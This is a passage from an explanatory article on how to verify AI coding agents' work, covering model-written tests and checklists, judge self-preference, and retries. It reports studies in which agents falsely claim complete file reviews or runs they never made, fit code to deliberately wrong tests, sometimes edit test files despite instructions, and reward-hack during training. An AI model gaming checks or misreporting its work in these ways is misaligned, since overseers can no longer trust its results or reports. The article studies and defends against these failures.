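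Most of the scripts were wrong at first. After one round, only 15% to 27% both reproduced the original bug and passed on the developers' fix, depending on the model and benchmark. After four rounds, 31% to 56% did. Yet when Kuang and colleagues replaced the scripts with a judge model that assessed the requirement directly, the system solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks on average.

Bad scripts can still rank patches usefully if their errors affect all patches alike. Suppose four of the ten scripts are right and the other six check for behavior that no patch produces. A good patch passes four scripts and a bad patch perhaps one, so the good patch ranks first. But someone deciding whether to accept the good patch would see four out of ten as a failure. The ranking goes wrong when a patch and the scripts share an error, which can happen in REAgent because both depend on the same generated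 requirement.

### Separating the test writer from the coder

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce such shared errors by having separate agents write the test and the patch. The first agent writes a test from the problem report and the unfixed code, without seeing any patch. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the unfixed code, and then freezes it. The second agent writes the patch and can revise it up to five times using the test's results, but it can't edit the test.

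The researchers kept the second agent the same, an open model called Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and changed who wrote the tests. They also measured how often the test failed on the unfixed code and passed on the developers' fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Source of the tests | Failed before the fix, passed after it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Same model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
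| Same model, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | All, by selection | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained model did harm because the second agent revised its patches to satisfy wrong expectations. Better tests helped, and the strong model, GPT-5.6-sol, also benefited from tests written by a separate GPT-5.6-sol agent, solving 85.7% of the tasks instead of 81.5%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it gained only 0.7 percentage points. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks involve more separate behaviours than one focused test can cover.

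One Django task shows how the separation can help. The first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The separate test checked that an empty list raised an error. It failed, which led the second agent to correct the patch. An agent that had overlooked empty lists in its code might well have overlooked them in its own test too.

The researchers call their tests independent in the sense that the test writer works in a separate context and the coder can't change the test. They don't claim that the two agents' errors are statistically independent, since both can misread the problem report in the same way.

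Requiring a test to fail on the old code doesn't ensure that it checks for the right behavior. Suppose the old billing program charges no late fees. A test that expects 4.90 euros on day 30 fails on that program, as required, and then passes on the new function with the `>=` error. The requirement only excludes tests that pass with or without the change.

### Writing the tests first

Konstantinou and colleagues recommend keeping the specification, the code and the tests separate. In their better condition, the tests came from a fresh conversation in which the model never saw the code. Their results therefore don't support simply having an agent write its tests before its code in one session. If the agent misreads the rule, writes a test that expects 4.90 euros on day 30, and then writes code to satisfy it, the code and the test will agree on the wrong amount, just as they do when the error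 starts in the code.

An agent that writes its tests first can't copy expected values out of the finished function, unless it revises the tests later. The tests may still use a stand-in for the real function, so someone has to confirm that the real one runs.

An early test also gives a person something short to check before the agent builds on it. For the late fee, the agent could list its expected results for an invoice of 245 euros:

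| Days late | Expected fee |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0 |
| 30 | 4.90 |
| 31 | 4.90 |

A clerk with the contract can see that the second row is wrong without reading any code. Once the clerk corrects the row and the agent can no longer change it, the faulty function would fail a test built from that row.

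## Checklists written and scored by models

The clerk could correct the late-fee table because every row had one right answer that anyone could work out from the contract. A market report or an explanation of a medical symptom has no such set of answers, so people often judge it with a checklist of yes/no questions. Increasingly, models both write the questions and answer them.

### Three kinds of checklist

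People use the word "checklist" for three different things:

| Checklist | Who writes the items | Who answers them | What an answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for an output ("the total matches the invoice") | The person who wants the work, or an expert | A reviewer or a program | The output and its source |
| Steps an agent reports ("I read every file") | The person who sets the task, or the agent | The agent | The agent's own account, unless someone compares it with the log |
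| Criteria that a judge model scores (a rubric) | An expert or a model | The judge model | Whatever is in the judge's prompt, often just the request and the answer |

Suppose the invoice agent enters 254 euros instead of 245 and then completes this list:

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the record include a total? | Yes |
| Is the total a plausible amount for this supplier? | Yes |
| Are the dates and currency in the right format? | Yes |
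| Have you checked the total against the invoice? | Yes |

The first three answers are true and have nothing to do with the error. The agent can give the last one without opening the invoice again, or after opening it and misreading it again. Here is a version that demands evidence and also covers the late-fee function:

| Item | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the printed total and compare it with the record. | "Total: EUR 245.00"; the record has 254 | Fail |
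| Copy each line amount from the invoice and have a program add them up. | 120 + 80 + 45 = 245; the record has 254 | Fail |
| Quote the late-fee rule and run the function for 30 and 31 days. | "more than 30 days"; 4.90 and 4.90 | Fail |

An agent that misread the total could still "quote" 254. A program should therefore search the text of the invoice for the quoted words and make the comparison itself. If the invoice is a scan without reliable text, someone other than the agent has to read the figure. Adding up the invoice lines may catch the error anyway.

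### Steps the agent says it took

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared what agents said they had read with the log of what they had read. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap.

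These counts limit how much evidence the claim "I read every file" can provide. Agents covered every file in 366 runs. If they had said so every time, 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true. The claim would then raise confidence in full coverage from 32% to 47%, and by less if some agents that covered everything didn't say so. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

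Agents' admissions of unfinished work seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' completion reports with records of what they did. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required results on two test cases, but it had never run that version of the program.

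An agent can report a step it really took and still claim more than that step establishes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the real client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user next tried, it hung. The paper recommends that reports state the conditions of each test and what remains to be checked, so the agent should have written that it had tested start-up only with a stand-in.

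### How models write and score the items

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, present a software library that implements ten published ways of making and scoring checklists. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes yes/no questions, usually from the request.
2. Optional steps merge duplicates and drop items that a model can't apply.
3. A judge model answers the questions, one at a time or all together.
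4. Software combines the answers into a score.

The simplest score is the share of items answered yes. If item *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, the score is

sum of *wᵢ* over the items answered yes / sum of all *wᵢ*.

This kind of averaging can hide a decisive error. Suppose an invoice checklist has ten items and the judge correctly fails only the one about the total. With equal weights, the record scores 90%. If the total has a weight of 100 and the other items 20 each, the score is 180/280, or 64%, which still passes a 60% threshold. A record with the wrong total can't be used to pay the supplier, so a record that fails that item should be rejected whatever its average.

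Judges can make the same mistake without a formula. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge comparing two comic sketches. The checklist required each sketch to name a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. The judge noted that neither sketch met this requirement, then chose the one that satisfied four of the five items.

Zhou and Tan sort the ways of writing items into five groups:

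- **Direct:** a model writes items from the request, sometimes with a reference answer.
- **Contrastive:** a model compares better and worse answers and writes items that separate them.
- **Inductive:** a model turns reviewers' comments into general items.
- **Deductive:** a model breaks down qualities that experts have defined, such as coherence, into questions.
- **Interactive:** a model extracts items from records of people and models thinking aloud while they evaluate something.

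The inductive, deductive and interactive methods use human judgment, but each produces one checklist for a whole set of tasks. Such a checklist can include an item for whether the total matches the invoice, but it can't specify that the total should be 245. The direct and contrastive methods produce a new checklist for each task, which can include that task's facts if the model writing the items has them and states them correctly.

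### Items written after the answer

A model that reads the finished record before writing the checklist may copy the record's errors into it. If the record gives the wrong total, 254 euros, the model may write "Does the record give a total of 254 euros?", and the record will pass. The checklist can also repeat the record's omissions, since the model is less likely to include an item about the due date if the agent left it out.

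Some methods deliberately derive checklist items from existing answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) prompts a model with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and asks for two to six items that the preferred answer satisfies better. This is a reasonable way to find out what people value if they chose well. But if they preferred a fluent answer that contains a false claim, the items will reward fluency.

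No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a checklist changes when its writer has seen the answer. The RubricBench annotators wrote their items from the request alone to guard against this bias, but the study didn't compare those items with ones written after seeing an answer. The closest evidence on a similar task comes from Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that tests caught fewer faults when the models writing them had seen the faulty code.

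*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of checklist that a separate model used to review coding agents' work, one drawn from the task alone and the other from the task and the agent's claims. The task-only checklist led to slightly better final work in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, and to worse work in the fourth, by 2.2 points. This is a weak test of the bias, because both reviewers could see the agent's changes and the second was instructed to try to disprove each claim.

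### Agreement with human ratings

The usual evidence for checklists is that their scores agree with people's preferences. Zhou and Tan took 100 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. The direct method gave the preferred answer a higher score in 75 pairs, a lower score in 10 and the same score in 15. On news summaries, scores from general checklists also correlated well with expert ratings.

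In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested when a checklist makes a model's judgments agree more closely with human ratings. They used GPT-4o and seven smaller open models as judges, and compared six ways of writing the checklist items. The judges chose the better answer in 885 pairs and rated 250 single answers on a five-point scale.

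When choosing between two answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Several judges did best when they used a checklist only for pairs on which their repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. When the judges rated single answers, which is closer to deciding whether to accept an answer, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No method of writing checklist items was best in every case.

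To find out which items helped, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the change in agreement, using only the smallest judge. In a sample they read by hand, about 60% of the helpful items restated a key element of the request, and about 30% covered something important but not stated in the request. The researchers considered more than 85% of the items that reduced agreement usable, and 77% of those usable items overlapped with items that people had written.

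Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this. On the single answers, the correlation between the experts' ratings was only 0.35 for the easier tasks and 0.52 for the harder ones. A correct checklist item can therefore lower a judge's agreement with the raters.

One of the six methods prompted the model to consider possible answers when writing the checklist items. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the plain method produced an item asking whether the response had applied the power rule correctly, while this method produced one asking whether the response had simplified the derivative to 4x + 5. The second item contains the expected result, so the judge only has to compare the response with it. But if the model that wrote the item had got the derivative wrong, a judge following it would reject correct answers and pass answers with the same mistake.

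### What model-written lists leave out

RubricBench measures how much depends on who writes the items. It consists of 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge, for example because the worse answer is longer or sounds more confident. Seven judges compared the answers without a checklist, with items they had written themselves, and with items written by people. Picking at random would be right half the time. The results for three of the judges were:

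| Judge | No checklist | Own items | Human-written items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written checklist items than with items they wrote themselves. Adding more model-written items didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 checklists instead of 4. With only two human-written items, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own.

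The five methods of writing items in the study missed 46% to 74% of the human-written items, and 54% to 76% of the items they produced matched nothing on the human lists. The study calls these unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh, because Furuhashi and colleagues found that items appearing only on model-written lists often covered points worth checking. The accuracy gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary work, since the study used cases selected because they mislead judges.

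In one RubricBench request, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human-written items check whether the answer points out the missing rate and requests it, while the model-written items check the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes. Using the model-written checklist, the judge rejected an answer that requested the rate and accepted one that made up a rate of 3%. A schema that requires a due date similarly pressures a model to invent one when the date is missing.

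Model-written checklists can make a model judge less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which checklist items generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests more directly whether passing a model-written list is evidence that an answer is good. The researchers altered answers so that they passed every item on a model-written list, then scored them with a list written by experts. The expert score rose significantly for only one of the three list-writing models, Opus 5, where it rose by 11%. When the researchers instead made answers fail the expert list, the answers lost 40% to 65% of the items they had been passing on the model-written lists. Failing a model-written list therefore seems to be better evidence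 that an answer is bad than passing it is that the answer is good.

### High scores with false facts

Expert-written items are better, but a high score on them still doesn't show that an answer is true. The best-known set of such items is in HealthBench (2025), a medical benchmark for which large panels of clinicians wrote items for each question. Rubrics have also proved useful for training. Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists as a training signal in 2025, and Farrow, Li and colleagues note in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) that two later projects improved models' HealthBench scores by training on rubrics. They also cite evidence that such training can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

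Farrow and colleagues tested whether a rubric score falls when an answer becomes medically wrong. A model inserted one error into an otherwise unchanged answer, and the benchmark's own judge scored both versions with the same rubric items. There were 13 types of error, including a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis and an invented study. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read a sample of the pairs and concluded in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

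On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the original answer and the faulty version most often received identical scores. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the faulty version 60% of the time on HealthBench, where chance would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two rubric items per question instead of eleven, the original's win rate was close to chance. The reviewers agreed in every sampled case that wrong doses and wrong thresholds would change treatment, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected worst.

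A checklist item can catch an error only if it covers the incorrect fact. Clinicians can foresee that an answer might advise someone with chest pain to wait, and write an item for that, but they can't list every dose or extra diagnosis an answer might include.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared general checklist items with specific ones on 490 pairs of correct and false answers. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, a general item would be "Is the answer factually correct?" and a specific one would be "Does the answer state that the immune system attacks the insulin-producing cells?" When the judge was Qwen3-14B, a small model, the correct answer won 58% of the time with general items and 79% with specific ones, again counting ties as half a win. With GPT-4.1 the rate rose only from 79% to 83%, probably because the stronger model had already learned more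 of the facts.

The model that wrote the specific items had access to parts of the research abstracts that the correct answers came from. That makes the test generous, but it also shows that the items helped by giving the judge information it might not have had.

Farrow and colleagues also tried a system that split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. In 380 HealthBench pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, which would leave someone with many flags to review, and nobody had established how many of those claims were wrong.

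### When the judge wrote the answer

When the same model is both agent and judge, it can wrongly tick even an item with a definite answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using items that a program could check, so they knew the right answers. Some items were instructions such as "no commas", and others were unit tests for short programs, where the judge had to say whether the code would pass.

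On the programming items, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time. But it was about 20 times as likely to tick a failed item for its own code as for code by models from other families. This had little effect on its overall accuracy because most of its verdicts were on other models' code. The two Claude models were about 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to tick failed items for their own code. On the simpler instructions, most judges also favored their own output, but the effect was statistically significant for only two of the twelve.

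A model could show this bias without recognising its own work, if it repeats the same misunderstanding when it acts as the judge.

A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. On HealthBench, with its 48,562 items on 5,000 conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. (Before relying on any judge, one should compare its verdicts with human labels for the kind of work it will see.)

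### Tying each answer to evidence

A passed checklist adds evidence of correctness when its items come from outside the agent and each answer requires looking at something that could contradict it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* gives its reviewing model similar instructions. The model starts in a fresh context and lists the task's requirements, giving the most important ones the most weight. It must then run the agent's program and work out the expected result from the task, without reusing the agent's logic. For each item, it records what it ran and what happened. If it can't run a decisive check, it must report the item as unverified.

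In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own checks. The reviewer tried a case with a negative balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original format had no room for. The agent reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests.

Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of review with asking the agent to check itself before finishing. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points:

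| Check before finishing | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Agent runs its work and reads the output | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Separate model reviews the changes, with items from the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |

The strongest form of self-checking always told the agent that its work had failed verification, whether or not it had. This gained 6.0 and 6.2 points but raised costs by about half or more. These figures measure how much the checks improved the finished work, not how many wrong outputs would have passed them. The reviewer was also a different model from the agents, so the improvement from its review can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

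The model's answers to the checklist need checking as well as the items. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sets a useful standard for what counts as a check. Running the finished program on a specific input or querying the service the agent set up counts, but writing "looks correct" doesn't. A narrow check counts only for the property it examines. For example, checking that a payment file exists doesn't show that the total is right.

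It also helps to try the checklist on a bad output before using it. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that drops items that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. For the invoice, one could score a record known to have the wrong total. The item "Does the record include a total?" would still get a yes, so it does not help check the amount.

The form should also allow "unverified", for the same reason a schema should permit null for a missing date. A reviewer who has the record but not the invoice can't truthfully answer yes or no to "Does the total match?"

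## Retrying or training until the check passes

When an output fails a check, the agent usually gets another try, and many systems rerun the agent until an output passes. Each retry gives a wrong output another chance to pass the same check, so a pass after retries is weaker evidence of correctness than a pass on the first attempt.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks. It gets 50 of them right 90% of the time and can't do the other 50 at all. The check passes every correct output and 10% of wrong ones.

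On the first attempt, the agent produces 45 correct outputs, which all pass. It also produces 55 wrong outputs, 5 on the easy tasks and 50 on the impossible ones, and 5.5 of these pass. So 45 of the 50.5 accepted outputs, or 89%, are correct.

Now let the agent try each task up to eight times, with independent attempts, and stop at the first pass. Practically every easy task passes sooner or later, and the accepted output is correct with probability

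0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 98.9%,

which gives 49.45 correct outputs and 0.55 wrong ones. An impossible task fails all eight times with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The other 57% of the impossible tasks, about 28.5 of them, end with a wrong output that passed. The agent now has 78.5 accepted outputs, and only 63% are correct.

Sorting the accepted outputs by the attempt on which they passed shows where the damage occurs:

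| Passed on attempt | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.00 | 5.50 | 89% |
| 2 | 4.05 | 4.55 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 4.05 | 8% |
| 4 to 8 | 0.04 | 14.93 | under 1% |
| All | 49.45 | 29.03 | 63% |

By the third attempt almost all the easy tasks have passed and dropped out, so the agent is mostly retrying tasks it can't do.

This wouldn't happen if all the tasks were equally hard. Suppose the agent had a 45% chance of getting each of the 100 tasks right, the same average as before. On any attempt, 45% of outputs would be correct and pass, and 5.5% would be wrong and pass. The share of passes that were correct would be 45 / 50.5, or 89%, on the eighth attempt as on the first. Retries would only increase the number of accepted outputs. With mixed tasks, a failed attempt is evidence that the task is one of the impossible ones, so an output that passes after a failure is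 less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first attempt.

The calculation assumes independent attempts. If an agent gives the same wrong answer every time, a fixed test will always return the same result, so retrying has no effect.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the success rate into the chance that some output passes and the chance that a passing output is correct. In the example, eight attempts raise the chance of a pass from 50.5% to 78.5% but lower the chance that a passing output is correct from 89% to 63%. The product of the two, which is the share of tasks that end with a correct accepted output, rises only from 45% to 49%.

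Whether that gain is worth having depends on how much harm a wrong output does. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until their solutions passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on those solutions. The share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests rose with the number of attempts, and they traced the rise to a split between easy and hard tasks like the one above. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. The models, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, are now old. In the 100-task example, if a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt does slightly more harm than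 good, because it adds 4.05 correct outputs and 4.55 wrong ones.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic check had passed. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both passing and failing solutions. People judged 28% of the passing solutions wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Some of the solutions judged wrong probably reached the right final answer by faulty reasoning, so the figures may overstate the problem for someone who needs only the answer. Error rates from two judge models followed the same trend but reached only 24% and 13% in the last group.

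### Fixing the fault or fitting the check

An agent can usually learn from a failed check because it sees an error message, such as "expected 0, got 4.90" for a late fee on day 30. It can then make the test pass by correcting the rule, which makes the fee right for every invoice, or by fitting the check, which means making a change that satisfies this test but leaves other invoices wrong.

An agent may do this because it misunderstands the failure, without intending to deceive. Its intent hardly matters to someone relying on the pass. NIST, the US standards institute, takes this view of evaluations, where a solution the evaluator didn't intend can mean the evaluation no longer measures what people think it does.

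On an ordinary task it is hard to tell a fitted solution from a real one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that cannot be passed honestly. The researchers took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and had a model change the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. In the other version, the tests also contradict each other. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers removed any altered tests that the developers' fix or the unchanged code could pass. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore shows that the agent fitted its work to the tests.

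GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained a single wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contained a single wrong value, it passed 2.9%.

Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution that the agent may find, so these figures don't give the share of GPT-5's ordinary passes that were fitted. They matter most for tasks the agent can't do. In the 100-task example, suppose fitting got the agent through 54% of the impossible tasks instead of 10%. A single run would then produce 72.5 accepted outputs, of which 45, or 62%, would be correct. That is about as low as the share after eight blind attempts. The example is only illustrative, since an agent may behave differently when a task is too hard than when a test is wrong.

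Zhong and colleagues also found that letting agents submit several times, with a report of the failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the pass rate on the tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Feedback therefore helped agents solve real tasks but also made fitting to the tests more common.

### Results for newer models

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2026 on 348 of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 fitted their work to the tests in 28% to 30% of runs, compared with 18% for Fable 5.

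The same models could behave very differently after harmless experience. Liang and colleagues first gave each agent ten small jobs in which a test was out of date and updating it was the right fix, and the agent kept notes. With those notes loaded, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed. A rate measured on a fresh agent may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for one that has been working on a project for months.

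Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 new, small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never wrote a solution to fit the incorrect test in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Among these three, the rate rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, but that comparison was exploratory and the planned test of pressure was inconclusive. Only 27% of the solutions that fit the incorrect test came with a report that clearly explained the conflict, so reading the agent's report wouldn't have exposed most of them.

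The fitting was partly due to the instructions. Ozer and Nti asked for a function that followed the specification, but added that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they also stated that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, there was no fitting in any of the 280 runs, across seven models. Clear instructions may help less on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop if it found a flawed test, but it still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

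### High scores on visible examples

An agent can also do badly on unseen cases when the visible cases contain no errors. *AgentSWE* tests coding agents on building other agents from a written requirement, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. For each such task, the builder gets two example cases and can submit its work repeatedly to get a score and feedback. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six unseen cases. In eleven runs, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

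Fitting explains only part of that drop. The unseen cases deliberately cover requirements that the two examples leave out, and many of the delivered agents crashed or ran out of time. Five other tasks allow a fairer comparison, because the builder starts with a working agent and the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, the builders gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Fitting doesn't explain all of this gap either, because the benchmark keeps the version with the highest visible score. If scores vary by chance, the highest score is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new cases.

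Hiding every example would be a poor response. The translation agents scored 0 on unseen cases with no examples and averaged 34.3 with two. The average for presentation-making agents rose from 4.2 with no examples to 33.5 with two. Going from two to four examples did not improve the translation score, and the presentation score fell to 15.2. Each figure averages only three builds, so the fall may be due to chance.

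### Training against a check

Reinforcement learning also selects for outputs that pass the check, but on a larger scale. The model produces many outputs, a check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the check passes some wrong outputs, training makes those more likely too. Retrying gives wrong outputs more chances to pass without changing the false acceptance rate, but training can raise that rate because the model's remaining errors are increasingly ones the check misses.

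*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a reward that they could earn without solving the task, and kept the true score for evaluation only. Only two of eight models learned to exploit the reward on their own. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which showed the exploit, before reinforcement learning. All of these models learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two had exploit rates above 96% in the final evaluation. A few bad examples in earlier training data can evidently determine whether an imperfect test is safe to train against. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows a similar gap on two reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose sharply in training but stagnated or fluctuated on test questions.

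*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for rubrics. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with one judge model scoring its answers against a rubric. Three stronger judges from different companies scored the same answers, but their scores weren't used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three outside judges rejected.

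| Training judge | Subject | Newly ticked items that outside judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the outside judges on 83% of items in the untrained model's medical answers, but that figure covers only answers produced before the model was optimised for GPT-4o-mini's scores. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave the medical model kept rising almost to the end of training. But on HealthBench, another outside measure, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

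Even with the stronger judge, outside judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a judge could apply them faithfully and still reward a worse answer. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score fall during training while the total rises.

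All these comparisons treat the outside judges as a better standard, though those judges also make mistakes. To address this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and looks at whether the gap between their scores grows, rather than how large it is. A judge that is always too generous raises its scores by a constant amount, which can't explain a gap that grows during training.

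### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record the number of attempts and attach it to the output. The software around the agent should count the attempts, including any times the agent ran the check before submitting. If five agents work in parallel and only the passing result is kept, that also counts as five attempts. In the 100-task example, a limit of two attempts keeps 49.05 of the 49.45 correct outputs and raises the share of passing outputs that are correct from 63% to 83%. But more tasks end without a result, and someone has to deal with them.

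A final check that the agent never sees can catch outputs fitted to the first check as well as wrong outputs that passed it by chance. Suppose the 78.5 outputs accepted after eight attempts go once through a second check with the same error rates. If its misses are independent of the first check's, about 2.9 wrong outputs remain and 94% of the accepted outputs are correct. But if someone sends the second check's error message back to the agent, it becomes another visible check, and the next version of the output needs a new hidden one.

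Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests brought fitting to the tests close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks, so it makes sense to show some tests and withhold others. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) does this, keeping the private tests outside the agent's workspace and reporting separate scores for the two sets. A large gap between the scores may mean that the agent fitted its solution to the visible tests.

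*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that withheld tests only slightly improved the detection of fitted solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, because a judge model already caught the clear cases. Judges do less well on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86% to 89% of fitted solutions on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, so withheld tests are probably more useful there.

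Test files also need protection. The agent should have read-only access at most, and the final run should use clean copies. Instructions aren't enough. Every agent in Ozer and Nti's study was told to leave the test file alone, and two of the models sometimes edited it anyway. But those edits account for only 27 of the 264 fitted solutions in the main experiment, so protecting the file would not have prevented most of them. Protection also stops an agent from repairing a test that is out of date. The agent therefore needs a way to report a bad test and stop, and someone has to read the reports. When Zhong and colleagues offered this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

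Checks that developers have used many times need replacing, even if no agent has seen them. A developer who rewrites an agent's instructions until it passes the hidden tests is also retrying, and gradually fits the agent to those tests. A separate measure used to decide when to stop training has the same weakness, so the final score should come from a third measure. New checks take time to write, and their scores aren't comparable with the old ones unless developers run both sets of checks on the same outputs for a while.

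A new model is another reason to re-examine passed checks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on selected SWE-bench Pro tasks and found violations that made the pass unearned in 73% of those by Claude Fable 5 and 11% of those by its successor, Fable 5.1. The figures were 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Some models passed every task in the set, so these rates may not be typical of the whole benchmark.

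## What happens when later work builds on an undetected error

Once an output has passed its check, it usually becomes the input to more work. Suppose the late-fee function still charges from day 30, the agent's own test expects 4.90 euros on that day, and the agent reports the function as finished. Three more requests follow:

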